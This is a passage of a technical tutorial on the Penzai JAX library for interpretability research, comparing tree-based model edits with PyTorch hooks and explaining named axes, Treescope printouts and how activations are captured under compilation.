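`BranchAndAddTogether` gives every branch the same input and adds their outputs. `TransformerBlock` has no logic of its own. According to Penzai's *TransformerBlock*, it is a `Sequential` with a more informative name, so readers can recognize a block in a printout and find it by searching for its type.

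The arrangement of attention and the MLP within a block affects what an ablation measures. If a researcher removes the attention output in a Llama block, the MLP in the same block receives a different input, so the measured effect includes the change in the MLP's output. In a GPT-NeoX block, the MLP's output stays the same, and only later blocks receive a different input. Effects of the same size in Pythia and Llama can therefore come from different paths through the model.

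The feedforward layers differ as well. GPT-NeoX has an ordinary MLP with biases. Llama has no biases, but its MLP has a gate, a second set of hidden values that scales the first:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{in}}\,x\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Penzai's *build_llamalike_feedforward* assembles this layer from simpler primitives so that users can patch the activations inside it. The gate is a branch of the tree, so a researcher can ablate or record it separately from the values it scales.

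In both families the attention layer is a `pz.nn.Attention` with a `Softmax` inside, so searching for these types finds the attention patterns in either family. Like `HookedTransformer`, Penzai achieves this uniformity by reimplementing each architecture.

### Named axes

The `Head` in the first section applied its softmax with `dim=-1`, the last dimension, which is correct only if the keys come last. The attention pattern for ten tokens is a 10 × 10 table, so a softmax over the wrong dimension raises no error. It makes the columns sum to one instead of the rows, which changes the model's output. With a batch of prompts and 16 heads, the table becomes a four-dimensional array, and a newcomer has to look up the order of its dimensions.

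Penzai's layers refer to dimensions, or axes, by name. A `NamedArray` wraps an ordinary JAX array and gives each axis either a name or a position, but never both. Operations act on the axes that have positions and repeat themselves over those that have names. To take a softmax over the keys, a programmer temporarily turns that one axis into a positional axis:

```python
# raw: an ordinary array of attention scores, [16, 10, 10]
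scores = pz.nx.wrap(raw).tag("heads", "seq", "kv_seq")

s = scores.untag("kv_seq")              # positional: (10,)

# named: heads 16, seq 10
p = pz.nx.nmap(jax.nn.softmax)(s)       # one softmax per head and query
pattern = p.tag("kv_seq")               # all three axes have names again
```

`untag` removes the name, and `tag` puts it back. Between them, `nmap` takes a function written for ordinary arrays and returns one that accepts named arrays. Here, `jax.nn.softmax` receives a vector of ten scores for one head and one query. `nmap` uses JAX's `vmap` internally, but it maps over the named axes of the arguments, whereas with `vmap` the programmer specifies the axes when wrapping the function.

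Code written for one prompt therefore runs on a batch if the extra axis has its own name. Johnson uses this for interventions. His example adds an axis called "worlds", which holds several versions of the same computation, and inserts a layer that copies activations from one world to another. The model's other layers need no changes because they apply the same computation to each world.

Named axes also reduce the reshaping a researcher has to do. In `ScaleHeads`, the expression `pattern * self.scale` multiplies an array with three named axes by an array with one. Penzai matches the axes called "heads" and repeats the multiplication over the others. With positional axes, the researcher would first have to find the head axis and reshape the 16 numbers to fit, perhaps to `(16, 1, 1)`. The expression `pattern[{"heads": 3}]` selects one head's pattern.

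Haliax, the library behind Levanter, inspired part of this design. It provides its own versions of functions such as `dot` and `mean` that take axis names as arguments. According to the named-axis tutorial from Penzai (2024), this is convenient but requires a separate wrapper for every operation. Penzai can lift any existing JAX function, but most need an `untag`, an `nmap` and a `tag` around them, and passing a named array directly to `jnp.sum` raises an error. Haliax also stores an axis's size with its name. Penzai uses plain strings because a researcher editing the model would otherwise have to keep sizes repeated in many layers consistent.

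### Reading a model with Treescope

A transformer with dozens of blocks, each divided into primitives, has a very long printout. Treescope, which started as part of Penzai and is now a separate package, displays the model in a notebook as a tree whose branches the user can open and close. Layers of the same type have the same colour. Treescope summarises each array in one line with its shape, mean, standard deviation, bounds and a count of special values, whereas Python's own printing fills the screen with numbers when an object contains large arrays. For the query weights in Gemma 7B's first block, this line lists 16 heads, an embedding size of 3,072, a projection size of 256, a mean of about $-1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ and a standard deviation of 0.0072. Treescope can also draw the arrays as heat maps if the user chooses, shortening large ones.

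Next to every part of the tree is a button that copies the path to it as a Python function. In an example from Penzai's *Pretty-Printing With Treescope* (2024), the copied path fetches a weight array from an MLP:

```python
(lambda root: root.sublayers[6].sublayers[0].weights.value)(mlp)
```

Equinox's `tree_at` takes this kind of function as its first argument, so a researcher can print an Equinox model with Treescope, click on the layer to replace, and paste the resulting function into `tree_at`.

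The Treescope package can display Penzai, Equinox, Flax NNX and PyTorch models, as well as ordinary JAX and NumPy data. Flax uses it in its display function, `nnx.display`, which falls back to plain printing if Treescope is not installed. For Equinox, Flax NNX and PyTorch models, the printout lists layers and parameters but omits the steps in `__call__` or `forward`, because Treescope can display only what the model object contains.

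Most of Treescope's output is valid Python. Pressing the "r" key turns on roundtrip mode, which adds the full module path to every class name. A user can then copy a printed layer, paste it into another cell and run it to get an equivalent layer. After inserting layers into a model, a researcher can also print the result to check their placement, then use the text to rebuild the altered architecture.

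### What the printout leaves out

Penzai's package page says that users can see everything a model does by printing it. The library's guide makes the narrower claim that the printout fully specifies the model's structure. In the guide's demonstration, `pz.unbind_params` replaces each parameter in an MLP with a labelled slot, and pasting the printed text back into Python rebuilds the structure.

The printout does not include the model's weights. Roundtrip mode replaces an array with a reference to the original object, which works only in the same Python session and while that object still exists. A printout in a paper's appendix would preserve the architecture of an edited model, but readers would need a separate file for its parameters. They would also need the values of the side inputs, because the printout contains the name `token_positions` but not the positions the researcher passed in.

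The printout also identifies each primitive by its class name and fields without showing its code. For `Softmax` or `AddBias` the name is enough. With a researcher's own layer it may not be:

```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Adjust(pz.nn.Layer):
    amount: float

    def __call__(self, x, **side_inputs):
        return x + self.amount
```

This layer prints as `Adjust(amount=2.0)`, and it would print the same if `__call__` multiplied by the amount instead. Penzai does not enforce its convention that a layer should do a single thing. Someone could put the whole `Head` from the Equinox section into one Penzai layer, and the printout would show the four matrices but not the softmax.

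Functions stored as attributes can hide more, since they can carry data of their own:

```python
def make_shift(amount):
    def shift(x):
        return x + amount
    return shift

small = pz.nn.Elementwise(make_shift(1.0))
large = pz.nn.Elementwise(make_shift(100.0))
```

Treescope identifies a function by its name and its location in the source code, which are the same for `small` and `large`. The number that distinguishes them is not a field of the layer, so JAX does not list it among the leaves. A researcher who searches the tree for arrays and numbers will miss it, and `grad` cannot differentiate with respect to it. Storing the amount in a field, as `Adjust` does, solves both problems. For functions from a public library, such as `jax.nn.relu`, the name is enough if the reader has a compatible version of the library.

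Combinators with custom logic also contain hidden steps. `Attention` prints as five children with descriptive names, but the rule that sends the pattern and the values to the fifth child, the output step, is in the class's code. A researcher who wants the output step to receive the queries as well has to write a new combinator. `Sequential` avoids this problem because Penzai marks its `__call__` method as final to prevent accidental overrides, and Treescope labels subclasses of `Sequential` in the printout.

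Even the standard primitives can contain a quantity that an interpretability researcher wants. The last `Linear` layer in Gemma's attention multiplies by a weight array with the axes "heads", "projection" and "embedding", and sums over the first two at once. As in the efficient code that Elhage and colleagues describe, no activation holds a single head's contribution to the residual stream. Named axes make it easy to compute, though. With `mixed` as the input of that layer, the researcher sums over "projection" alone:

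```python
weights = attn.attn_value_to_output.sublayers[-1].weights.value
per_head = pz.nx.nmap(jnp.dot)(weights.untag("projection"),
                               mixed.untag("projection"))
# named axes: heads, seq, embedding
```

Summing `per_head` over the heads gives the layer's ordinary output, apart from rounding. To make the contributions available to interventions, a researcher can replace `Linear` with two layers, one that computes `per_head` and one that sums it over the heads. Storing `per_head` takes 16 times as much memory as storing the layer's output.

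## Changing a model by editing a copy, compared with registering hooks

Penzai's `pz.select` works on any pytree and returns a changed copy, rebuilding every parent between the edited layer and the root. A PyTorch hook instead adds behaviour to the original model.

A small network with three affine layers is enough to show the difference:

```python
from penzai.models import simple_mlp

key = jax.random.key(0)
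mlp = simple_mlp.MLP.from_config(
    name="mlp", feature_sizes=[8, 32, 32, 8], init_base_rng=key)

# MLP
#   sublayers[0]  Affine        8 -> 32
#   sublayers[1]  Elementwise   relu
#   sublayers[2]  Affine       32 -> 32
#   sublayers[3]  Elementwise   relu
#   sublayers[4]  Affine       32 -> 8
```

### Selecting nodes and changing them

`pz.select(mlp)` returns a selection that contains one node, the whole model. The user then chains methods, each of which searches only inside the nodes selected so far. Penzai's *Selection* documents the full set, and these are the ones most edits need:

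| Method | Effect |
|---|---|
| `at_instances_of(pz.nn.Affine)` | selects the three affine layers |
| `at(lambda m: m.sublayers[2])` | selects the node that the function points to |
| `pick_nth_selected(1)` | keeps one of the selected nodes, counting from zero |
| `insert_after(layer)` | adds a layer after each selected node |
| `apply(f)` | replaces each selected node with the result of calling `f` on it |
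| `set_sequence([a, b, c])` | replaces the selected nodes, in order, with the listed ones |
| `remove_from_parent()` | deletes the selected nodes |

The function passed to `at` may depend only on the tree's structure, as with Equinox's `tree_at`. `apply` suits replacements that reuse the old layer, such as a low-rank adapter around a linear layer. When the replacements differ from place to place, `set_sequence` is a better fit. For example, one `set_sequence` call can replace every MLP layer of a transformer with a linear approximation fitted to that layer.

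`insert_after` and `remove_from_parent` work only on elements of a list or tuple and raise an error elsewhere. The five children of an attention layer are named fields, so a researcher who wants to add a step after `input_to_query` has to wrap the child instead:

```python
attention = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)
edited = (
    attention.at(lambda a: a.input_to_query)
    .apply(lambda child: pz.nn.Sequential([child, new_layer])))
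```

Deleting a layer is not always the same as ablating it. In a Llama block, the MLP layer follows a normalization layer inside a `Residual`. If a researcher removes only the MLP layer, the normalization stays, and the block computes

$$y = h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$$

instead of $y = h$. The shapes still match, so the model runs without complaint. To ablate the MLP layer, the researcher has to remove the whole `Residual` around it.

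### What the copy shares with the original

This edit halves the output of the second affine layer:

```python
halved = (
    pz.select(mlp)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Affine)
    .pick_nth_selected(1)
    .insert_after(pz.nn.ConstantRescale(0.5)))
```

According to Penzai's *SelectionHole*, the library moves selected nodes out of the tree and replaces each one with a placeholder that stores the node's path. Here the placeholder is at `sublayers[2]`. `insert_after` replaces it with two layers, the original `Affine` and the new `ConstantRescale`, so the copy needs a new six-entry list and a new `MLP` object to hold that list.

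As Penzai's *Guide* explains, the edited model shares its weights and biases with the original, so a variant of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up little extra memory. Whether the copy also reuses the other layer objects doesn't affect the result, because they are immutable. Calling `mlp(x)` still runs the five layers in the old list, which doesn't refer to the new list.

The parameters themselves are mutable, however, and this is where the separation between the two models ends:

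```python
p = halved.sublayers[2].sublayers[0].weights     # a Parameter object
p.value = 0 * p.value                            # changes mlp as well
```

Fine-tuning the copy would alter the original in the same way. A researcher can prevent this by calling `pz.freeze_params` on the model first, which replaces each parameter with an immutable snapshot. Freezing also breaks the link between layers that share a parameter, such as a tied embedding and unembedding.

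### The same edit as a hook

In PyTorch, the network and the edit look like this:

```python
net = nn.Sequential(
    nn.Linear(8, 32), nn.ReLU(),
    nn.Linear(32, 32), nn.ReLU(),
    nn.Linear(32, 8))

def halve(module, inputs, output):
    return 0.5 * output

handle = net[2].register_forward_hook(halve)
net(x)                                           # with the edit
handle.remove()
net(x)                                           # without it
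```

With Penzai, the user chooses between the edited copy and the original by calling `halved(x)` or `mlp(x)`. The hook version uses the same call, `net(x)`, for both, so the result depends on whether earlier code left the hook registered.

Hooks and Penzai edits also differ when a network uses the same module twice. A hook is attached to the module, so it runs both times. A Penzai edit is made at a position in the tree, so a researcher can halve the output of a repeated layer at one position only.

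A forward hook also runs after the layer has run, so it can discard the layer's output but cannot avoid computing it. Replacing the layer in the tree avoids running it. Johnson gives linear approximation as an example of an edit that is hard to express with hooks. Penzai's `LinearizeAndAdjust` takes the original layer as a child and computes its linear approximation around a chosen input. PyTorch users can replace a module by assignment, but that changes the original model.

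### The argument against hooks

Johnson objects that hooks make users manage global state. A hook changes an object that other code also uses and stays in place until someone removes it, so it can affect a later run without anyone noticing.

`register_forward_hook` stores the function on the shared module, so every notebook cell or evaluation script that uses `net` in the same session gets the halved output. Calling this hook "global" is imprecise, because it is attached to `net[2]` and cannot affect a different model. The warning about global state in PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* applies to a function that puts a hook on all modules at once. This distinction offers little protection to a researcher who works with one model all day.

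The hook also stays on the model after the experiment it was written for. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* calls this the "main footgun" of PyTorch hooks and gives the example of a user who debugs a broken hook, registers the corrected version, and now has both on the model. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* tells readers to call `reset_hooks()` after every use of `add_hook()`.

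Whether anyone notices depends on the edit. A hook that returns an array of the wrong shape will usually cause an error, but most interventions keep the shape. Printing `net` does not help, because PyTorch's printout lists the modules and omits their hooks. Consider a notebook cell that measures the effect of ablating a layer:

```python
def ablate(module, inputs, output):
    return torch.zeros_like(output)

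baseline = net(x)
net[2].register_forward_hook(ablate)
effect = (baseline - net(x)).abs().max()
```

The first time the cell runs, `effect` is correct. If the researcher then changes `x` and reruns the cell, the old hook is still on the model, so the baseline is already ablated and `effect` is exactly zero. The researcher may conclude that the layer does not matter for the new input.

In JAX the problem is worse, because a compiled function would ignore a hook the user registers after tracing and keep applying one the user has removed. An edited Penzai model has a different tree structure, so `jit` compiles a separate program for it, which takes extra time.

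### Replies: automatic removal and intervention schemas

Within PyTorch, the usual reply is to remove the hook automatically. The handle that `register_forward_hook` returns also works as a context manager, an object that Python's `with` statement cleans up at the end of a block:

```python
baseline = net(x)
with net[2].register_forward_hook(ablate):
    ablated = net(x)
effect = (baseline - ablated).abs().max()
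```

Leaving the `with` block calls `remove()`, as the PyTorch source code in Caffe2's *Python API* shows. Python makes this call even if the code inside the block fails, so the cell gives the right answer however often it runs. TransformerLens' `run_with_hooks` and `model.hooks` do the same for hook points.

Gradients complicate this because backward hooks run during the backward pass, while `run_with_hooks` performs only a forward pass. According to the TransformerLens documentation, users have to turn off automatic removal, keep the hooks in place until they have called `loss.backward()`, and then remove them themselves. Attribution patching therefore again risks leaving hooks behind unless the whole computation runs inside a `model.hooks` block. The documentation is also inconsistent about which hooks the clean-up removes. It describes `run_with_hooks` as removing all hooks and `model.hooks`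 as removing only those it added. Anyone who wants a hand-registered hook to survive such a call should test that it does.

Context managers address most of the objection because the user can see where the change begins and ends, although the model is still shared inside the block. PyTorch users still have to copy the model, usually with its weights, to get an edited version that they can store in a variable and pass to other code without affecting the original.

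Another approach is to describe the intervention as data. In pyvene, a PyTorch library by Wu and colleagues (2024), users write an intervention schema, a configuration that specifies where to intervene and what to do there. Johnson contrasts this approach with global hooks, and Dumas describes pyvene as a declarative framework for causal interventions. A researcher can read the configuration before a run and keep it with the results, which is harder with hooks scattered across notebook cells.

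A schema therefore offers some of the visibility of a Penzai printout, but it records only the change, while the printout of an edited Penzai model also shows the steps around it. Users also have to learn the schema's own vocabulary for places and operations. In Penzai, users write an ordinary layer and put it in the tree, but someone must first rebuild the model from Penzai's parts.

### How tree edits go wrong

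Editing a copy introduces the risk of running the wrong one:

```python
(pz.select(mlp)
 .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Affine)
 .insert_after(pz.nn.ConstantRescale(0.5)))

mlp(x)                                           # the ordinary output
```

The code never assigns the edited copy to a variable, so the experiment runs on the original and measures an effect of zero, like the faulty hook experiment. If the code instead assigns the copy back to `mlp` and the user runs that cell twice, each affine layer has two rescaling layers after it, and its output shrinks to a quarter.

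Queries by type can match more than the user intended. In the Gemma 7B model that Johnson prints, applying `at_instances_of(pz.nn.Linear)` to a whole block would select the four projection matrices in the attention layer, but also the `Linear` that holds the learned scale of the preceding normalization and the `Linear` layers in the MLP half. Selecting `pz.nn.Attention` first restricts the search to the projections.

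A search with `at_instances_of` can match fewer nodes than expected. Selected nodes cannot contain one another, so by default it returns only the outermost matches. `MLP` and `Affine` are both subclasses of `Sequential`, so searching for `pz.nn.Sequential` in the example selects only one node, the entire network. With `innermost=True`, it selects the three affine layers. A search can also find nothing, such as a search for Llama's `RMSLayerNorm` in a Pythia model, which uses `LayerNorm`. An empty selection is valid, so a later `apply` returns the model unchanged.

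Paths break when the layout changes. If a researcher inserts a layer after `sublayers[0]`, the second affine layer moves from position 2 to position 3. A path saved earlier, such as `lambda m: m.sublayers[2]`, now leads to the first ReLU. Paths copied from Treescope break in the same way. `pick_nth_selected` still works when an edit inserts other types of layer, but its count shifts when an edit adds or removes a layer of the type it counts.

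A few lines of code catch many of these mistakes:

```python
site = (
    pz.select(mlp)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Affine)
    .assert_count_is(3)
    .pick_nth_selected(1))

def run(model):
    return model(pz.nx.ones({"features": 8})).unwrap("features")

before = run(mlp)
same = site.insert_after(pz.nn.ConstantRescale(1.0))
halved = site.insert_after(pz.nn.ConstantRescale(0.5))

assert jnp.allclose(run(same), before)
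assert not jnp.allclose(run(halved), before)
assert jnp.allclose(run(mlp), before)
```

`assert_count_is` stops the program if the query matches the wrong number of nodes. Multiplying by 1 should not change the output, so the first assertion tests the insertion itself. The next one fails if the edit never reaches the output, but it can also fail when a correct intervention has no effect. The last one fails if something has changed the shared parameters.

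An edit in the wrong place could still pass all of these tests. Penzai's *Selectors and Selections* (2024) recommends looking at the selection before changing it, and Treescope draws boxes around the selected nodes to show it. An edit with a known result is a stricter test. For example, halving the last affine layer must halve the network's output.

### Naming a location

Hooks need an address too, and libraries differ in how they write it. These are the ways to refer to the sixth block of a transformer or to its output:

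| Library | Address |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, GPT-2 | `model.transformer.h[5]` |
| Hugging Face, Llama | `model.model.layers[5]` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` |
| TransformerLens, `HookedTransformer` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerLens, `TransformerBridge` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
| Penzai | `.at_instances_of(TransformerBlock).pick_nth_selected(5)` |

The Hugging Face addresses are module paths, which follow each model's own code. `HookedTransformer` names and Penzai types stay the same across model families because both libraries reimplement the models, so trees have no advantage over hooks in this respect. TransformerLens also supports searches like Penzai's, because it accepts a function that tests each hook name. If no name passes the test, the model runs without the hook, much as an empty selection leaves a Penzai model unchanged.

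A correct address does not guarantee that the value there has the expected form. Dumas reports that since version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, Qwen and Llama layers return a tensor, where they used to return a tuple containing it. The change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The following hook shows how that can happen:

```python
def zero_fifth_token(module, inputs, output):
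    output[0][:, 4] = 0
```

With the older versions, `output[0]` takes the activation out of the tuple. Its dimensions are prompts, tokens and features, so the hook zeroes the activation at the fifth token of every prompt. With the newer versions, `output` is the activation itself and `output[0]` is the first prompt, so the hook zeroes the fifth feature of every token in that prompt and leaves the other prompts unchanged. The hook runs without an error and changes the model's output in both cases.

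nnterp, the library that Dumas built on the tracing library NNsight, deals with this by always reading and writing the tensor at `layers_output[5]`, whichever form the layer returns. When it loads a model, it also checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that interventions affect the result, that attention weights sum to one where it gives access to them, and that skipping layers preserves causality. Dumas says these tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day, but describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs.

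This change does not affect a Penzai model, because it takes only the weights from Hugging Face and runs its own forward pass. The model still depends on Penzai's conventions, which have also changed. The library's current neural-network system differs from the one in its first release. Experimenters should record the version of whichever library supplies the forward pass and repeat the checks after an upgrade.

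## Reading activations out of compiled functions

The Equinox wrapper `Recorded` saved a layer's output by passing it to `log.append`, and it worked only without compilation. A few lines of JAX reproduce the problem:

```python
log = []

@jax.jit
def layer(x):
    hidden = jnp.tanh(x)
    log.append(hidden)
    return 2 * hidden

layer(jnp.ones(3))                               # log: one placeholder
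layer(jnp.zeros(3))                              # log: the same placeholder
log[0] + 1                                       # UnexpectedTracerError
```

On the first call, JAX traces `layer`, so `append` puts a placeholder in the list instead of an array of numbers. JAX then compiles the operations it recorded, the `tanh` and the multiplication, and runs the compiled program on the array of three ones. JAX does not record the `append` because it is not an array operation.

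On the second call, JAX already has a compiled program for arrays of this shape and type, so it runs that program instead of the Python function, and the list does not change. An input of four numbers would make JAX trace the function again and add a second placeholder to the list. The length of the list therefore reflects how often JAX traced the function, though JAX's documentation does not guarantee this.

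JAX's *Errors* page calls the stored placeholder a leaked value. JAX raises an error only when later code uses the value, which in a notebook may be many cells later. The error message includes the compiled function and the line that created the value, but JAX cannot determine which line stored it. Running the function inside `with jax.checking_leaks():` raises the error as soon as the function returns. The checker is experimental, can report false positives, and slows the program by disabling some of JAX's caches.

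Updating an ordinary Python value inside a compiled function fails without raising an error. In JAX's *Stateful computations*, a compiled method that adds 1 to a counter and returns the result gives 1 on each of three calls, because tracing fixed that number in the compiled program. An intervention meant to start at the tenth call would never start if it counted calls this way.

### Returning the activation

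The basic remedy is to make the activation part of the function's result:

```python
@jax.jit
def layer(x):
    hidden = jnp.tanh(x)
    return 2 * hidden, hidden

output, hidden = layer(jnp.ones(3))              # hidden contains numbers
```

The compiled program now returns `hidden` on every call. This also works with gradients, since `jax.grad(f, has_aux=True)` lets `f` return other values along with the scalar that JAX differentiates.

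In a deep model, every function between the activation and the top has to pass the extra value along. Here is a small stack of MLP blocks that returns its hidden activations:

```python
def mlp_layer(p, x):
    hidden = jax.nn.relu(x @ p["in"])
    return hidden @ p["out"], hidden             # changed

def block(p, x):
    out, hidden = mlp_layer(p, x)                # changed
    return x + out, hidden                       # changed

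def stack(params, x):
    saved = []                                   # changed
    for p in params:
        x, hidden = block(p, x)                  # changed
        saved.append(hidden)                     # changed
    return x, saved                              # changed
```

Reading one kind of activation required changing all three functions, and any other code that calls `block` now receives a pair where it expects an array. If the next experiment needs attention patterns, the researcher must make similar changes along a different path. Passing information down to a layer causes the same problem. Penzai's *Data Effects* (2024) gives the example of adding dropout to an Equinox model, where every class that contains the new layer must change to pass random keys to it. Several JAX libraries handle this passing of values for the user, including Flax with its `sow` method and Oryx with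 `harvest`.

`stack` also appends to a list while it runs. This works under `jit` because `stack` creates the list itself and returns it, so nothing outside the function changes and JAX can treat the function as pure. Both of Penzai's designs rely on this kind of local mutation.

### Penzai's first design: requests and handlers

Penzai's first neural-network system, which its documentation calls V1, kept every layer and leaf immutable and created mutable objects only for the duration of a call. *Data Effects* builds the idea up from a list like `saved`. In slightly shortened form, the result is:

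```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Marker(pz.Struct):
    pass                                         # a function will go here

@pz.pytree_dataclass
class SaveHere(pz.Layer):
    save: Any = Marker()

    def __call__(self, x):
        self.save(x)
        return x

@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Collect(pz.Layer):
    body: Any

    def __call__(self, x):
        log = []                                 # a new list for each call
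        temporary = (
            pz.select(self.body)
            .at_instances_of(Marker)
            .set(log.append))
        return temporary(x), log
```

A researcher inserts `SaveHere` at each activation they want to read and wraps the whole model in `Collect`. When the wrapped model runs, `Collect` copies the model and replaces each marker in the copy with a function that appends the activation to a local list. It then runs the copy, returns the output and the list, and discards the copy. The layers between `SaveHere` and `Collect` need no changes, and `jit` can compile the wrapped model because its fields contain only immutable objects.

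In the tutorial's own version of `Collect`, the `__call__` method takes `x` but mistakenly passes a global notebook variable, `example_input`, to the model. The method would therefore return the same activations for every input. The mistake doesn't affect the tutorial's results, because the tutorial calls `Collect` only with `example_input`.

V1 generalises this pattern into what Johnson calls data effects. A marker is a request, and the wrapper that deals with it is a handler. Since a model can have several handlers, each one first replaces its requests with references that carry its ID. The field that starts out as `Marker()` in the example goes through these stages in V1:

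| Stage | Content of the field | Mutable? |
|---|---|---|
| after the user inserts the layer | `SideOutputRequest` | no |
| after the user adds a handler | `HandledSideOutputRef`, with the handler's ID | no |
| during a call | `SideOutputEffectImpl`, which stores values | yes |
| after the call | `HandledSideOutputRef` again | no |

Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024) uses the built-in versions to collect the attention patterns of every block:

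```python
collecting = pz.de.CollectingSideOutputs.handling(
    pz.select(model)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
    .insert_after(pz.de.TellIntermediate()))

output, collected = collecting(inputs)
```

Each entry in `collected` contains the path of the inserted layer, a tag and the value. V1 used the same mechanism for random numbers, state such as a key-value cache, and side inputs such as attention masks. Calling a model that still contains an unhandled request raises an error.

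### Why Penzai changed it

*Data Effects* describes the system as fully opt-in, so people whose models use no effects don't need to think about it. Penzai's *Changes in the V2 API* later listed ways this was not true in practice, most of them involving shared parameters.

V1 required every parameter to appear in the tree exactly once. If an embedding and an unembedding used the same matrix, a handler further up the tree stored the matrix, and both layers contained a reference to it. A printout of the unembedding showed the reference instead of the weights. To edit such a model, a researcher had to detach the handler's references, make the change and reattach them. Many language models tie these two matrices, so users could encounter effect handlers without having asked for them.

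Models with state needed handlers too, and the handler IDs and references added boilerplate. Handlers also prevented users from applying a JAX transformation to a single block of a model, because an outer handler may put mutable objects in the block when the model runs, and `jit` cannot accept those as part of its input. For the same reason, users could not save memory by rematerializing a single block, which means discarding its activations after the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass.

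### The second design: variables as leaves

The second design, V2, has been the default since version 0.2.0, and Penzai keeps the old one under `penzai.deprecated.v1`. Layers are still immutable, but a leaf of the tree can now be a variable, a mutable Python object with a label and a value. An optimizer changes a `Parameter` between runs, while a layer can change a `StateVariable` during a run. Saving activations takes one short layer, shown here on the network with three affine layers from the previous section:

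```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class SaveIntermediate(pz.nn.Layer):
    store: pz.StateVariable                      # holds a list

    def __call__(self, x, **side_inputs):
        self.store.value = [*self.store.value, x]
        return x

log = pz.StateVariable(value=[], label="relu_outputs")
saving = (
    pz.select(mlp)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Elementwise)
    .insert_after(SaveIntermediate(log)))

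x = pz.nx.ones({"features": 8})
saving(x)
len(log.value)                                   # 2
```

Assigning to `self.store` would raise an error because the layer is immutable, but the layer can assign to `self.store.value`. The network has two ReLUs, so each call adds two arrays of 32 numbers to `log`, in the order the layers run.

The `**side_inputs` in the signature is easy to forget because this network runs without it. A similar layer in *Changes in the V2 API* accepts only `x`, so calling it in a transformer would fail, because `Sequential` would also pass it the token positions.

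Python evaluates `SaveIntermediate(log)` once, so both inserted layers write to the same variable. This works for a layer that appends, but if the layer overwrote the old value, only the second ReLU's output would remain. To store the outputs separately, a researcher can use `apply` with a function that creates a new variable for each inserted layer.

### Compiling a model with variables

JAX cannot treat a variable as an array or a pytree, so passing `saving` to a function compiled with plain `jax.jit` raises an error. The user has to take the variables out first:

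```python
log.value = []

# 1. Unbind: take the state variables out of the model
unbound, state = pz.unbind_state_vars(pz.freeze_params(saving))

# 2. Freeze: make immutable copies of their values
frozen = [v.freeze() for v in state]

# 3. Call statelessly
@jax.jit
def run(model, frozen, x):
    return model.stateless_call(frozen, x)

output, new = run(unbound, frozen, x)

# 4. Write the new values back
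by_label = {v.label: v for v in new}
for v in state:
    v.update(by_label[v.label])
```

Unbinding replaces each occurrence of a variable with a slot that has the variable's label. Inside the compiled function, `stateless_call` creates temporary variables from the frozen values, puts them into the slots and runs the model. It then freezes the temporary variables and returns their values with the output. The activations thus leave the compiled function as extra outputs, and the last step copies them into `log`.

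V1 worked in much the same way, using a temporary mutable object that existed only during the call, but a handler inside the model made the substitution. V2 makes the substitution where the model enters the compiled function, so a model that runs without compilation needs no handler.

Penzai uses labels to match values to slots. One variable may appear in many places, but unbinding lists it once. If two different variables share a label, unbinding raises an error. Penzai's *variables* describes a similar procedure for gradients, in which the user unbinds and freezes the parameters, then puts them back inside the function that JAX differentiates.

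For compilation alone, `pz.variable_jit` does all four steps:

```python
run = pz.variable_jit(lambda model, x: model(x))

log.value = []
run(saving, x)                                   # compiles; log has 2 arrays
run(saving, x)                                   # compiles again; 4 arrays
```

The second call recompiles because `log` is part of the input and its list has grown from empty to two arrays, which changes the tree structure. With a large model, this could make a loop over prompts extremely slow. Resetting `log.value` to an empty list before each call avoids this.

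According to Penzai's *variable_jit*, the function must receive every variable through its arguments. The lambda above does, because `model` is an argument. A function that took only `x` and used `saving` from the surrounding code would write to `log` from inside a trace, as the first example did with its list. `variable_jit` also doesn't specify how variables are sharded (divided among several devices). Users who need to control sharding have to unbind the variables themselves and call `jax.jit`.

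V2 also lets researchers compile one part of a model. Penzai's *Jitted* describes a wrapper layer that compiles the layer inside it and updates any variables that layer contains. Researchers can still inspect and edit the wrapped layer, and an edit triggers a new compilation. `stateless_call` provides the pure function that JAX requires for rematerialization and other transformations.

### Does this bring back hidden state?

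V1 kept a model strictly immutable between calls, which proved so inconvenient that Johnson allowed mutation again in marked places in V2. He had objected to PyTorch hooks because they make users manage global state, and V2 may be open to the same objection.

To some extent it does. An edited copy shares its state variables with the original, just as it shares its parameters:

```python
ablated = (
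    pz.select(saving)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Affine)
    .pick_nth_selected(0)
    .insert_after(pz.nn.ConstantRescale(0.0)))

log.value = []
saving(x)
ablated(x)
len(log.value)                                   # 4: two from each model
```

A researcher who assumes the first two arrays hold the ablated model's activations will be reading the ordinary model's. Forgetting to empty `log` between prompts causes similar mix-ups. If a layer both reads and writes a state variable, the same call can return different results at different times. Key-value caching relies on this because each call continues the text from the previous ones. If a researcher starts a new prompt without resetting the cache, the model's answers will depend on the old prompt.

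A forgotten hook can do more damage, however, because it can silently change the output of every later run. `SaveIntermediate` returns its input unchanged, appears in the printout of `saving`, and is not part of `mlp`. `pz.unbind_state_vars` lists every state variable in a model, and `stateless_call` runs the model without changing any of them. V2 therefore brings back the risk of stale data, but a user can find that data and avoid relying on it.

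The Gemma 7B tutorial, which uses V1, recommends keeping mutable state local and making sure that the model is immutable when it is at rest. V1's handlers enforced this. In V2 it is a habit, and a short function makes it easy to follow:

```python
def capture(model, x):
    log = pz.StateVariable(value=[])
    saving = (
        pz.select(model)
        .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Elementwise)
        .insert_after(SaveIntermediate(log)))
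    output = saving(x)
    return output, log.value

output, hidden = pz.variable_jit(capture)(mlp, x)
```

Every run of `capture` starts with an empty list, and no variable persists after the run ends. The argument `mlp` keeps the same structure, so if the researcher stores and reuses the compiled function, JAX does not recompile it for each prompt. The tree edit happens only while JAX traces the function, so it adds no time to later calls.

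### Callbacks from compiled code

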